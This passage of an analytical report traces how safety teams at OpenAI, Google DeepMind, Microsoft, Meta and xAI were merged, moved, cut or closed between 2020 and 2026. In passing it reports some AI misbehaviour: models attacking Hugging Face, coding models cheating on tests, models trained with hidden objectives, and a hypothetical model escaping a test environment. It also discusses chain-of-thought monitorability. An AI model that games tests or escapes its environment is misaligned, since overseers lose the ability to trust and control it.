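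On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had filed his claims against OpenAI too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims without ruling on OpenAI's safety record. Musk said he planned to appeal.

### Mission Alignment, February 2026

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati said she was leaving OpenAI. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed the team in the preceding weeks and transferred its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

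Mission Alignment's purpose, according to Platformer, was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. This largely meant explaining the mission to staff and the public, so the team's seven members could all move elsewhere without delaying any experiments. The name makes the team easy to mistake for a research group, and Gizmodo described it as what seems to have been the successor to Superalignment, but Superalignment looked for technical methods of controlling very capable AI.

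The team arguably still belongs in a history of safety work at OpenAI. People who keep asking whether a launch fits the company's mission can affect decisions, particularly if the chief executive listens to their leader. It is hard to tell from outside whether this team ever did. Achiam, the team's most senior advocate for the mission, resigned from OpenAI in early July 2026, about five months into his new role.

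News outlets count OpenAI's closed safety teams differently, partly for this reason. TNW called Preparedness the third safety structure OpenAI had dismantled, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. That count omits Mission Alignment, which Gizmodo's timeline includes.

### Safety moves under research, July 2026

The July 2026 reorganisation changed who managed the safety staff. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that month that he was leaving. He had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and taken over safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that his work covered aligning models and testing for dangerous capabilities.

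Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the new structure in a memo that Wired obtained. Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and the safety teams would report to her. Saachi Jain would run safety systems for the time being, under Glaese. By August OpenAI was calling Jain "our head of safety".

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Mark Chen's stated reason in the memo was that safety work had become harder than ever to coordinate because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter. He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

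This is unusually direct evidence that a strategy shift changed a safety organisation, because the executive who made the change said so. His reasoning makes sense. Suppose a separate safety team needs two weeks to get access to a new model, learn how to run it and report its findings. Two weeks is a small part of a six-month release cycle but a third of a six-week one, and the obvious way to save that time is to have safety staff work alongside the researchers from the start. The same reasoning can also justify running fewer tests. Gizmodo considered whether OpenAI was using talk of coordination to hide cuts to safety procedures meant to speed up products, and said there was no direct evidence of this.

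According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. If so, the company had probably moved away from the arrangement in between, and staff had reason to expect that it wouldn't last this time either.

It is unclear whether Heidecke objected to the merger. He was one of several experienced people who left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July, and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a "messy reorganization". In the same weeks, OpenAI was replacing commercial executives as it prepared to go public. An anonymous source told Axios that people saw the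 executive departures as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, though the source may not have been referring to safety staff.

### The dispute over Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI denied the report. TNW, which had relied on the report, added the denial to its article on 18 August, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. In a corrected article, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for inaccurate information and said it now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team.

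In both versions, the safety work continues under separate leaders for each kind of risk, and Scandinaro no longer runs all of it. TNW reported that he was staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems. The Financial Times hasn't disputed OpenAI's statement that the leaders for each kind of risk report to Jain.

Whether these people still make up a team remains disputed. OpenAI's statement is ambiguous, because leaders who all report to the head of safety could be running three branches of one Preparedness team or parts of three other teams.

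According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which relied on the Financial Times, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". That would be an unusual way to describe a change in which only one manager had moved. However, Brockman may have meant the July merger as a whole, in which case his comment is compatible with OpenAI's denial.

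Lists of the team's members and their managers in June and August would settle most of this. It would be more useful to know who now combines the results on different subjects into a single judgement about a model. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. TNW pointed out that Preparedness existed to make this sort of decision. OpenAI hadn't said who made it this time.

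### Three heads of Preparedness

Preparedness was unstable well before the summer of 2026. OpenAI formed the team in October 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor. It later moved him to a job on AI reasoning, and other researchers left the team soon afterwards, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him in July 2024. Around the end of March 2025, Candela chose to leave management and become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI.

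OpenAI then went about ten months without a new permanent head of Preparedness. In December 2025 it advertised the job with base pay of up to $555,000 a year, and in early February 2026 Altman announced that Scandinaro, who had been on a safety team at Anthropic, would take it. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reported both the salary and the hire. Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role" and said the two would work closely on changes across the whole company, but Scandinaro held the job for less than six months.

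Preparedness had three heads in 33 months, averaging under eight months each, and spent nearly a third of that time without one. The salary suggests that OpenAI took the vacancy seriously once it decided to fill it. But a new leader needs time to learn which tests work, hire people and win other executives' trust, and none of the three had a full year. A team may keep its name but still abandon one leader's projects for the next one's.

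The gap in 2025 also helps explain the dispute in 2026. When Candela stepped down, OpenAI said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including groups for evaluations and for safeguards. It gave decisions about risk to the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that Agarwal then chaired. But OpenAI later hired a new head of Preparedness, and Kolter included a preparedness team in the list he gave the jury in May 2026. Apparently the company could spread the work among several groups and still consider the preparedness team to exist. The Financial Times and OpenAI may be describing the same arrangement and disagreeing about what to call it.

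### How long a safety team lasts

The table brings together the four teams that closed or that the press reported as closed.

| Team | Began | Ended | Lifespan | Size at the end | Where people and duties went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | About 25 | Other research groups |
| AGI Readiness | Unclear | October 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Economists to Chatterji, the rest to other teams |
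| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | February 2026 | 16 months | 7 | Other teams; Achiam became chief futurist |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | July 2026, which OpenAI denies | 33 months | Unclear | Leaders for each subject, reporting to Jain |

These dates allow a rough estimate of how likely a researcher's team is to last through a long project. The three known lifespans total 59 months, so three endings in that time is a rate of about 5% a month. If the risk is the same every month, a team's chance of surviving a three-year project is 0.95^36, or about 16%.

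OpenAI's denial makes a large difference to the result. If Preparedness survived, there were only two endings in the same 60 months, the monthly risk falls to 3.3%, and the chance of lasting three years rises to about 30%. Leaving out Mission Alignment, on the grounds that it wasn't a research team, changes the figures again:

| | Preparedness ended | Preparedness survived |
|---|---|---|
| All three teams | 16% | 30% |
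| Without Mission Alignment | 18% | 43% |

All four figures are based on very few events. Even if everyone agreed on three endings, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from around 1% to around 70%. The figures are enough to suggest that a three-year plan is risky, but not to estimate the risk reliably.

The choice of teams also biases the estimated risk of closure upward, because these three were included only because they ended or were reported to have ended. OpenAI has other safety groups, such as Safety systems, which has had three leaders since 2024 but still exists. If three such groups had each lasted two years without closing, adding their 72 months to the total would lower the monthly risk to 2.3% and raise the chance of surviving three years to about 44%, even with Preparedness counted as closed. A proper estimate would need the starting date of every safety team OpenAI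 has had.

A team's work can also continue after the team ends. Some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed at OpenAI moved to teams where they could do similar projects, and the testing of models for biological and cyber risks continued after July 2026 in both versions of events. For both reasons, 16% and 30% probably overstate the danger to the research itself. Campbell's experience shows that some work does stop, and changes of leadership can end a project even when its team still formally exists. Based on what is public, neither effect is big enough to make the risk to a typical project as high as the risk to a team's name.

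### The argument over integration

OpenAI has defended most of these changes by saying that safety staff should work closely with the people who build the models. It gave this reason when it broke up Superalignment, and Mark Chen and Brockman gave a similar one in 2026. The argument is worth taking seriously because a separate team has disadvantages.

A safety team's access to models depends partly on where it sits in the company. A researcher who works alongside the people training a model can examine early versions, notice odd behaviour when it first appears and suggest changes while they are still easy to make. A separate team may see the model only when it is nearly finished and has a launch date. By then, changing the training method would mean discarding months of colleagues' work.

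Safety staff may also have more influence when they work within the teams that build the models. TNW's article sets out the case that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, because the people who write the assessments aren't the ones closest to the models. Many security organisations have moved specialists into the groups that build their systems for this reason. Engineers are probably also more willing to listen to a colleague who has helped them fix a problem than to a department they hear from only when it objects.

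Critics of integration worry that no one may assess a model's combined risks. The cyber group may find a model's cyber skills manageable, and the group that studies self-improvement may find the same of its ability to improve AI software. Together, these abilities might allow the model to break out of a test environment and then make itself more capable, and neither group would necessarily be responsible for checking for that. A named team responsible for the overall judgement can also be held to account by regulators, reporters and its own staff. TNW made this point about Preparedness, adding that the new structure gave the judgement to senior people inside the teams shipping the product.

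OpenAI can answer that its Safety Advisory Group does this job. That could work well, since a committee can bring together people from every subject. But committee members usually have other jobs and depend on what the groups choose to bring them. They are less likely than a full-time team to look for dangers nobody has reported.

The other worry is that launch work will take time from safety research when the same people do both, because research, unlike a launch, usually has no deadline. A researcher with two days a week for a long-term project can lose both to urgent testing, week after week, without anyone cancelling the project. Faster releases, which Mark Chen gave as the reason for the merger, make this worse.

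David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he argued that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his complaint that the company tends to fix problems only after they emerge. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

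Robinson knew the launch process well, so his criticism is credible evidence of pressure. It is much weaker evidence against the merger, because he blamed the company's culture and nearly all of his time there came before July 2026.

Separate teams didn't prevent this pressure either. In spring 2024, when OpenAI had both Superalignment and Preparedness, staff got just nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before launch, according to sources Meyer cites. A formally independent team can still lack the power to delay a launch, so the choice between a separate team and an integrated one may matter less than whether anyone responsible for safety can insist on more time.

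OpenAI has most of the evidence that would help to decide whether integration works. It could compare how many days before launch safety staff first got access to each model in the year before the merger and the year after. Timesheets or project plans would show how much of their time went to research not tied to a launch. The company could also list the occasions when a safety finding changed or delayed a model, and who made each decision, and check whether projects under way in June 2026 ever reached a result. If integration works as Mark Chen promised, safety staff should get access earlier and more findings should affect launches. If the critics are right, long-term projects should stall, and some later failures should involve risks that neither of two groups covered.

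Even good records from before and after July would be hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its intended use. It also began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. If safety staff now have more influence, the new requirements or the alarm that prompted them may be the reason, and the merger may have had no effect.

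Outsiders may get a partial view of how OpenAI's safety teams work. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would carry out assessments from inside the company, under rules that provide for discussions with employees. The assessors could ask safety staff when they first see a new model and how often a launch interrupts their research. However, their assignment is to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and may not extend to how OpenAI organises its teams.

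## Transfers and staff cuts at Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was putting its safety staff under its research managers, while Google was preparing to move a safety team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind, the lab that builds its Gemini models, to the division that handles public policy and lobbying. The team was supposed to keep its compute and headcount, so the transfer is a fairly clear example of a change in reporting line alone. Microsoft and Meta had earlier broken up or cut safety teams, and xAI seems to have had very few safety staff from the start.

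### DeepMind's new management

On 5 August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that Demis Hassabis was stepping back from running DeepMind, which he had cofounded, to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet. DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive.

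*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. DeepMind had also lost Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, which three DeepMind engineers blamed on the company's failure to prioritise coding abilities. Hassabis gave a different reason for stepping down as DeepMind's CEO. In a post quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026), he said it would let him concentrate on long-term strategy and on science, including his drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs.

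Safety staff at DeepMind had worked under Demis Hassabis, a chief executive with considerable independence from Google. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that many people trusted him to be a good steward of very powerful AI, and that some employees saw the reshuffle as a further loss of independence for the lab. Hassabis left his post on far better terms than Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI. He still advises DeepMind's leaders, but he doesn't approve budgets in that role.

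Kavukcuoglu may be as sympathetic to safety work as Hassabis, but he has had a more formal role in recent model releases, and he took over when the company badly wanted to ship the next one on time.

### The responsibility team's transfer

In late August, the Wall Street Journal's Erin Woo reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team to its global affairs division. She had seen the internal email announcing the move, according to Drecksler (2026) in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users.

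The transfer was part of a wider reorganisation due in early September. Staff told managers that the transfer would make the team less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports a concern that the team would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Some staff asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down.

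Google responded that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. Helen King, DeepMind's vice president for responsibility, gave assurances that the team would keep its compute and headcount (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*).

The transfer is well established, since the Journal saw the email and Google defended the decision. The evidence for the staff's objections is weaker. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* and the other accounts repeat the Journal's reporting, so they add no independent evidence.

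King's assurance about headcount and the refused requests may be connected. If Google had let everyone who preferred research stay in DeepMind, the team would have arrived in global affairs with fewer people, perhaps far fewer. But Google can keep a promise about headcount and still lose experienced testers, because those who can't transfer within the company can resign, and Google can replace them with people who have never tested a model.

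A fixed amount of compute can also cover less testing over time. In a hypothetical case, a team gets 100 units a year and a thorough test of one model takes 10, so it can test ten models. If the compute needed per test doubles every year because more capable models need longer and more elaborate tests, the same 100 units will cover five models in the second year and two and a half in the third. An assurance that the team will keep its compute doesn't prevent this unless it means that the allocation will grow with the work.

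### Google's earlier moves

In 2024 Google had moved people in the opposite direction. In *Building for our AI future*, it said it was moving the Responsible AI teams from its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group. Google presented these changes as a way to make responsibility clearer at every level.

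About two years later, Google defended moving responsibility staff away from where the models are built. Both explanations could be sincere. In 2024 the company may have thought its main problem was that these staff were too far from the models, and in 2026 that they were too far from one another. Still, people who planned their work around the 2024 arrangement couldn't rely on Google to keep it.

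Global affairs had previously housed the Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed internal projects against Google's AI principles, the company's published rules for developing and using AI. In January 2024 the team lost its leader and Google began restructuring it, according to four people cited in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. That same month, Pichai had put developing AI responsibly at the top of his list of company priorities.

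The Responsible Innovation team was small and did different work from the 90 people who test models, so what happened to it is a poor guide to what will happen to them. It does suggest that being part of global affairs doesn't protect a team from reorganisation.

### Who stayed in DeepMind

DeepMind's alignment researchers apparently did not move. In September 2026, Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* described Shane Legg, the lab's cofounder and chief AGI scientist, as the leader of its technical AGI safety teams. An unsigned Daily News summary, *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, states that teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security were staying at DeepMind. Both sources are weaker evidence than a statement from Google, but they are consistent with the Journal's report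 that some of the transferred staff had asked to join research groups remaining in the lab.

The two kinds of work already had separate leaders before the transfer. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, led by King and the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, that reviewed research, projects and collaborations against the AI principles. Legg led a separate AGI Safety Council on extreme risks from future systems. The two councils worked closely together, which is easier when their members work for the same lab.

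Two people left DeepMind's AGI safety work around the time of the transfer. Bilal Chughtai announced his resignation on 14 September. He says in DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) that he is extremely concerned about the direction of AI and that companies should slow down. Josh Engels wrote on 12 September that he had left three weeks earlier to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He said he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

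Both men gave reasons for resigning that concern the danger of AI in general rather than the transfer. Engels left around 22 August, before the Journal's report and the date the reorganisation was due to take effect. He could have heard about the plan internally, but he didn't mention it.

It is unclear how the responsibility team has fared since September. The safety reports on Gemini 4, which Google had not yet released at the time of the August reshuffle, may give some indication. A report that covers fewer risks than earlier ones, or describes testing that began later, would support the staff's fears. A thorough report would be weaker evidence against those fears, because much of the preparation for testing Gemini 4 may have happened while the team was still in DeepMind.

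### How a reporting line changes a team

A team can keep all its staff and chips after a transfer and still end up doing different work. Suppose a biologist on a testing team suspects that an unreleased model gives more help with dangerous experiments than existing tests detect, and she wants three months to design a better test. Her new division affects what happens next in four ways.

1. **Goals.** The head of her division sets its goals for the year. A research lab may well value a new method of testing for its own sake. A policy division has to answer regulators' questions and prepare documents for governments, often by a fixed date. These are useful tasks, and they may use up her three months without anyone rejecting her idea.
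2. **Performance reviews.** Her managers decide her rating and her chances of promotion. If they come from law or public policy, they may find it hard to tell a difficult new test from a routine one, while a well-received briefing for officials is easy to recognise. Ambitious staff will notice. Some will do more briefings, and some of the best testers will look for a manager who understands their work.
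3. **Access to models.** From outside the lab she may need to ask permission to use a particular version, and she has to know that it exists before she can ask. The Daily News summary states that Google's team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources. That doesn't necessarily include unfinished models or the conversations in which researchers mention what is wrong with them.
4. **Approval of findings.** Eventually somebody has to decide whether her result goes to the people planning the launch, to a government or into a published report. Her division also lobbies lawmakers about how strictly to regulate AI. An alarming result could weaken its case, so her managers have a reason to ask for more evidence or softer wording. Google's rules on publishing research can add a further round of approval.

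Even if the managers believed in safety and approved everything she brought them, she would still have less time for new tests and would find out about new models later. The changes also reinforce one another, because a team that sees models late has less to report, which gives its division less reason to value technical work over briefings.

These effects are plausible for Google, but there is no public evidence of any of them there. The staff's complaints most closely match the third, because they expected to see less of the Gemini teams' work. They were in a good position to know how much they had learned informally, but they objected before moving, so their complaints were predictions.

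The transfer could have advantages. DeepMind has launch dates to meet, and its managers were under heavy pressure to release Gemini 3.5 Pro. Managers in global affairs aren't judged on whether a model ships in June, so they may find it easier to support a tester who wants to delay one. Because the division deals with the whole company, a team based there could also look at risks in Google products that DeepMind doesn't run, and its results might reach senior lawyers and executives sooner.

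Critics of OpenAI's merger objected that the same managers would be responsible for both speed and caution. At Google, the transfer separates the testers from the managers responsible for speed, but puts them under people responsible for the company's political interests. Which arrangement is worse probably depends on what the testers find. A launch manager would most dislike a result that takes a month to fix, while a lobbyist might accept that delay but dislike a result that makes new legislation look urgent.

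### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers and engineers apply the company's responsible AI principles to its products. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven, mostly by moving people elsewhere in Microsoft. The company eliminated the rest of the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

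The two reductions happened for different reasons. According to a recording that Platformer obtained, John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told staff in 2022 that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. He said the team was evolving and that more of the work would happen in product groups. The 2023 cut was part of a companywide effort to save money, although Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that January.

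The team had already lost roughly three quarters of its people by the time of the layoffs. The seven who remained couldn't have advised many of Microsoft's product groups, which would have made the team look less useful to whoever chose the cuts. Reassigning the others a few months earlier had probably made it easier to close the team, whether or not anyone planned it.

A layoff usually starts with a savings target that senior executives divide among their departments. Each manager then looks for jobs to cut without delaying anything the company has promised. Advisory staff are vulnerable because it is hard to put a value on the scandal avoided when they persuade a product group to drop a harmful feature, whereas an engineer who maintains a service can point to the customers who would notice if it stopped.

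The 10,000 jobs were less than 5% of Microsoft's workforce but included everyone on the team. That contrast makes the company's treatment of the team look worse than it was, because managers often close a few small groups completely instead of cutting every group by 5%, which can eliminate many teams without anyone singling them out. The earlier reduction is better evidence of the company's priorities, because Microsoft's own executive linked it to the push for speed.

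Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules and reviews sensitive uses. It told Platformer that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in product groups and in that office over the previous six years. In May 2023 it put the total at nearly 350, just over a third of them full time. The claim that Microsoft had abolished its AI ethics work was therefore wrong, but former members of the Ethics and Society team had a reasonable complaint. They told Platformer that product teams often didn't know how to apply the office's principles, and that their team's job had been to show them how.

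Microsoft has since hired Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, who had set up an ethics unit there. As chief executive of Microsoft AI, he recently wrote a draft code of conduct meant to keep frontier models under human control, according to Observer. The code has a powerful sponsor because Suleyman is in charge of the products, but it doesn't replace a team that works directly with designers.

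### Meta's reorganisations

In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team. Most members joined the group making generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said the former members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company and that it would keep investing in safe development.

Meta's explanation resembles OpenAI's case for integration, but Business Insider had reported that layoffs and a restructuring earlier in 2023 had already left the team badly depleted. It also reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate with many other groups before it could act. If the reporting is right, the split dissolved a team that had lost much of its capacity months before, as at Microsoft.

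Meta made its next big AI cuts in October 2025, when Axios reported that it was eliminating about 600 jobs in Meta Superintelligence Labs, its main AI organisation. The cuts affected its long-established research lab, product groups and infrastructure staff, but spared a newer group building its most advanced models. Alexandr Wang, who ran the organisation, told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Safety researchers often do their work through such conversations. It is unclear how many of the 600 worked on safety, so the number is evidence only about what Meta wanted from its AI staff in general.

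The same week, the New York Times reported that Meta was also cutting more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, which checks products for privacy problems and compliance with regulators' demands. Meta said it was replacing many manual reviews with automated ones. The risk jobs were closer to safety work than most of the 600 jobs were, although they concerned privacy and had little to do with the dangers of frontier models.

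Automation can replace staff for routine checks, because a program can apply a known rule to a thousand product changes more consistently than a tired reviewer. Changes that don't fit any existing rule are harder, since somebody has to notice that they are unusual and send them to a person. Meta said it would keep people for complicated cases, so the outcome depends on how well the automated system identifies those cases.

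### xAI's small safety staff

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023, had a problem that no layoff was needed to cause. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that its safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. A month earlier, CNN had reported that three employees who worked on safety had announced that they were leaving. The report came out while users were prompting Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. The three gave no reasons. A source told CNN that Musk had long been unhappy about what he saw as excessive restrictions on Grok.

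If both reports use "safety" in the same sense, the three departures could have removed nearly the whole team. The reports may define it differently, because one of the people CNN named had worked on Grok's personality and behaviour, which the Post's sources might have counted separately. But the exact definition matters little for a team this small, because when one of three people resigns, the company might lose everything it knew about one kind of risk.

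A former employee told The Verge in February that safety was a "dead org" at xAI. Musk replied publicly that safety was everybody's job at his companies and dismissed separate safety departments as powerless. He is partly right, because some of the teams at other companies had little power. But someone still has to spend weeks testing for biological risks, and an engineer with a product to finish is unlikely to start that work unprompted.

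The Grok scandal gave xAI a reason to hire more safety staff, and the Post reported that the company had begun recruiting. New hires would have few experienced colleagues to learn from.

### Google's Ethical AI team

Google's Ethical AI team, which studied bias and other social harms, had earlier survived the loss of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had built and led it. Gebru left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She says Google fired her, while the company says it accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct by moving confidential files out of the company. She had been gathering material about how Google had treated Gebru.

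Google put the team into a new responsible AI organisation under Marian Croak, an experienced engineering executive. Samy Bengio, the senior manager who had supported Gebru and Mitchell, resigned that April. An organisation chart would have shown the team continuing under a more senior leader, but not that it had lost both founders and Bengio within five months.

### Comparing the cases

The last column of the table shows which of the four outcomes (loss of name, people, resources or work) the public evidence supports.

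| Case | Trigger | What changed | Company's explanation | Outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ethical AI, 2020–21 | Dispute over a research paper | Both leaders left; new management | Gebru resigned; Mitchell broke the rules | People |
| Microsoft Ethics and Society, 2022–23 | Push to launch OpenAI's models, then layoffs | About 30 people became seven, then none | More staff work on responsible AI elsewhere | Name, people and resources; probably some work |
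| Meta Responsible AI, 2023 | Layoffs and restructuring, then a push into generative AI | Members moved to product and infrastructure groups | They continue to support responsible AI | Name, people and resources |
| Meta risk reviews, 2025 | Efficiency drive | More than 100 jobs cut; more automated reviews | Routine decisions no longer need people | People; manual reviews reduced |
| xAI safety staff, 2025–26 | Unclear; Musk reportedly disliked restrictions | Three departures from a very small group | Safety is everyone's job | People |
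| Google AI responsibility, 2026 | Reorganisation of DeepMind | About 90 people moved to global affairs | Closer teams can do more for safety | None so far |

Google's 2026 transfer changed who has authority over the team and perhaps how early it sees models, so the staff who objected had a real concern. The transfer fits none of the four outcomes. The team still exists, King said it would keep its people and compute, and nobody has identified a cancelled project. Outsiders who watch only for closures or layoffs could miss a change like this for years.

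Most of the other teams worked on fairness, privacy or harm to users. Only Google's responsibility team clearly tested for catastrophic risks, so the table can't be used to estimate how often companies cut that kind of testing. Companies may be less likely to cut it, because outsiders would notice if a test promised in a safety framework was missing more easily than if designers stopped getting advice. Alignment research that isn't tied to a release has less of this protection.

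The older cases are more useful for seeing how reductions happen. The managers who decided on the cuts were responsible for launches and costs across the business, as are the managers of alignment and weapons-testing teams. At both Microsoft and Meta, the team had already shrunk considerably before the closure or split that made the news. Staff on safety teams elsewhere would have reason to worry when their managers begin lending people to product groups, even if the team's name and purpose haven't changed.

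## Control over what safety staff study, publish and can stop

A safety team can also lose influence without a transfer like Google's or any loss of staff. Its managers may favour research that helps the product, restrict what its members tell outsiders, or rewrite the rules that let its findings delay a launch.

### Which safety topics also help the product

Delaney and Guest assigned each of the 80 papers in their 2024 review of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to the topic that fitted it best. They considered three commercial reasons for each kind of work: protecting the company's reputation, satisfying regulators and making the product more useful.

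| Research topic | Papers | Likely effect on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 | Makes models much more helpful |
| Interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | 19 | Indirect, through better understanding of models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Allows use in higher-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some lessons for making models more capable |
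| Power-seeking | 3 | Could make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes models more reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little in the near term |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little, except wider deployment |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Helps AI agents work together |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Little, except wider deployment |

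The top four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers, or 86%. The largest topic includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train models to give answers people prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots far more pleasant to use.

Usefulness to customers explains only part of the pattern in what companies publish. Customers would highly value more honest models, but companies have published only three papers on honesty, perhaps because they keep commercially useful results to themselves. They have published 19 on interpretability, although few customers would notice progress in it. Anthropic published most of those 19, which may reflect its founders' interests or its wish to impress researchers it hopes to hire.

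The count also misses DeepMind's published research on how AI agents cooperate, because the search excluded papers whose titles lacked the right keywords or whose first author worked elsewhere. And it gives a paper by two people the same weight as one that occupied a whole team for a year.

A bigger difficulty is that the categories can hide agenda drift, the gradual movement of a team's research towards questions with a quicker commercial return. The human feedback category includes both work on improving chatbot answers and research on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. Debate might help people supervise systems smarter than themselves, but it needs years of work and does little for today's products. Suppose a team of ten has six people on debate and four on chatbot answers, and three years later it has two on debate and eight on chatbot answers. The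 team's size and category are the same, but it is doing far less work on the harder problem of supervising smarter systems.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) is a later count that covers more companies and defines safety more broadly. It examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while interest in problems that appear after release, such as bias, declined. Its categories differ from Delaney and Guest's, so the two counts can't show whether any one team changed focus.

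Delaney and Guest expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, though they thought Anthropic might continue. That prediction has not held up well. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and tested whether other teams could find it, and OpenAI researchers trained models on bad advice to study how misbehaviour spreads. A likely reason is that the topic quickly became commercially useful once customers began to encounter misbehaviour themselves, for example when coding models cheated on tests.

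In late 2024 OpenAI released a model that wrote out its reasoning before answering, because this made it better at maths and coding. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, also let safety researchers look for signs of bad intentions. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, called this a "happy coincidence" in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies discussed designs that could reason for longer while writing less of it down. If such designs work better, keeping models easy to monitor means giving up some capability.

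OpenAI says it still devotes significant resources to monitorability, meaning how easily people can follow a model's reasoning, and that may well be true. But a team can have plenty of money to measure how much a new design reduces monitorability and still have no say over whether the company adopts it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

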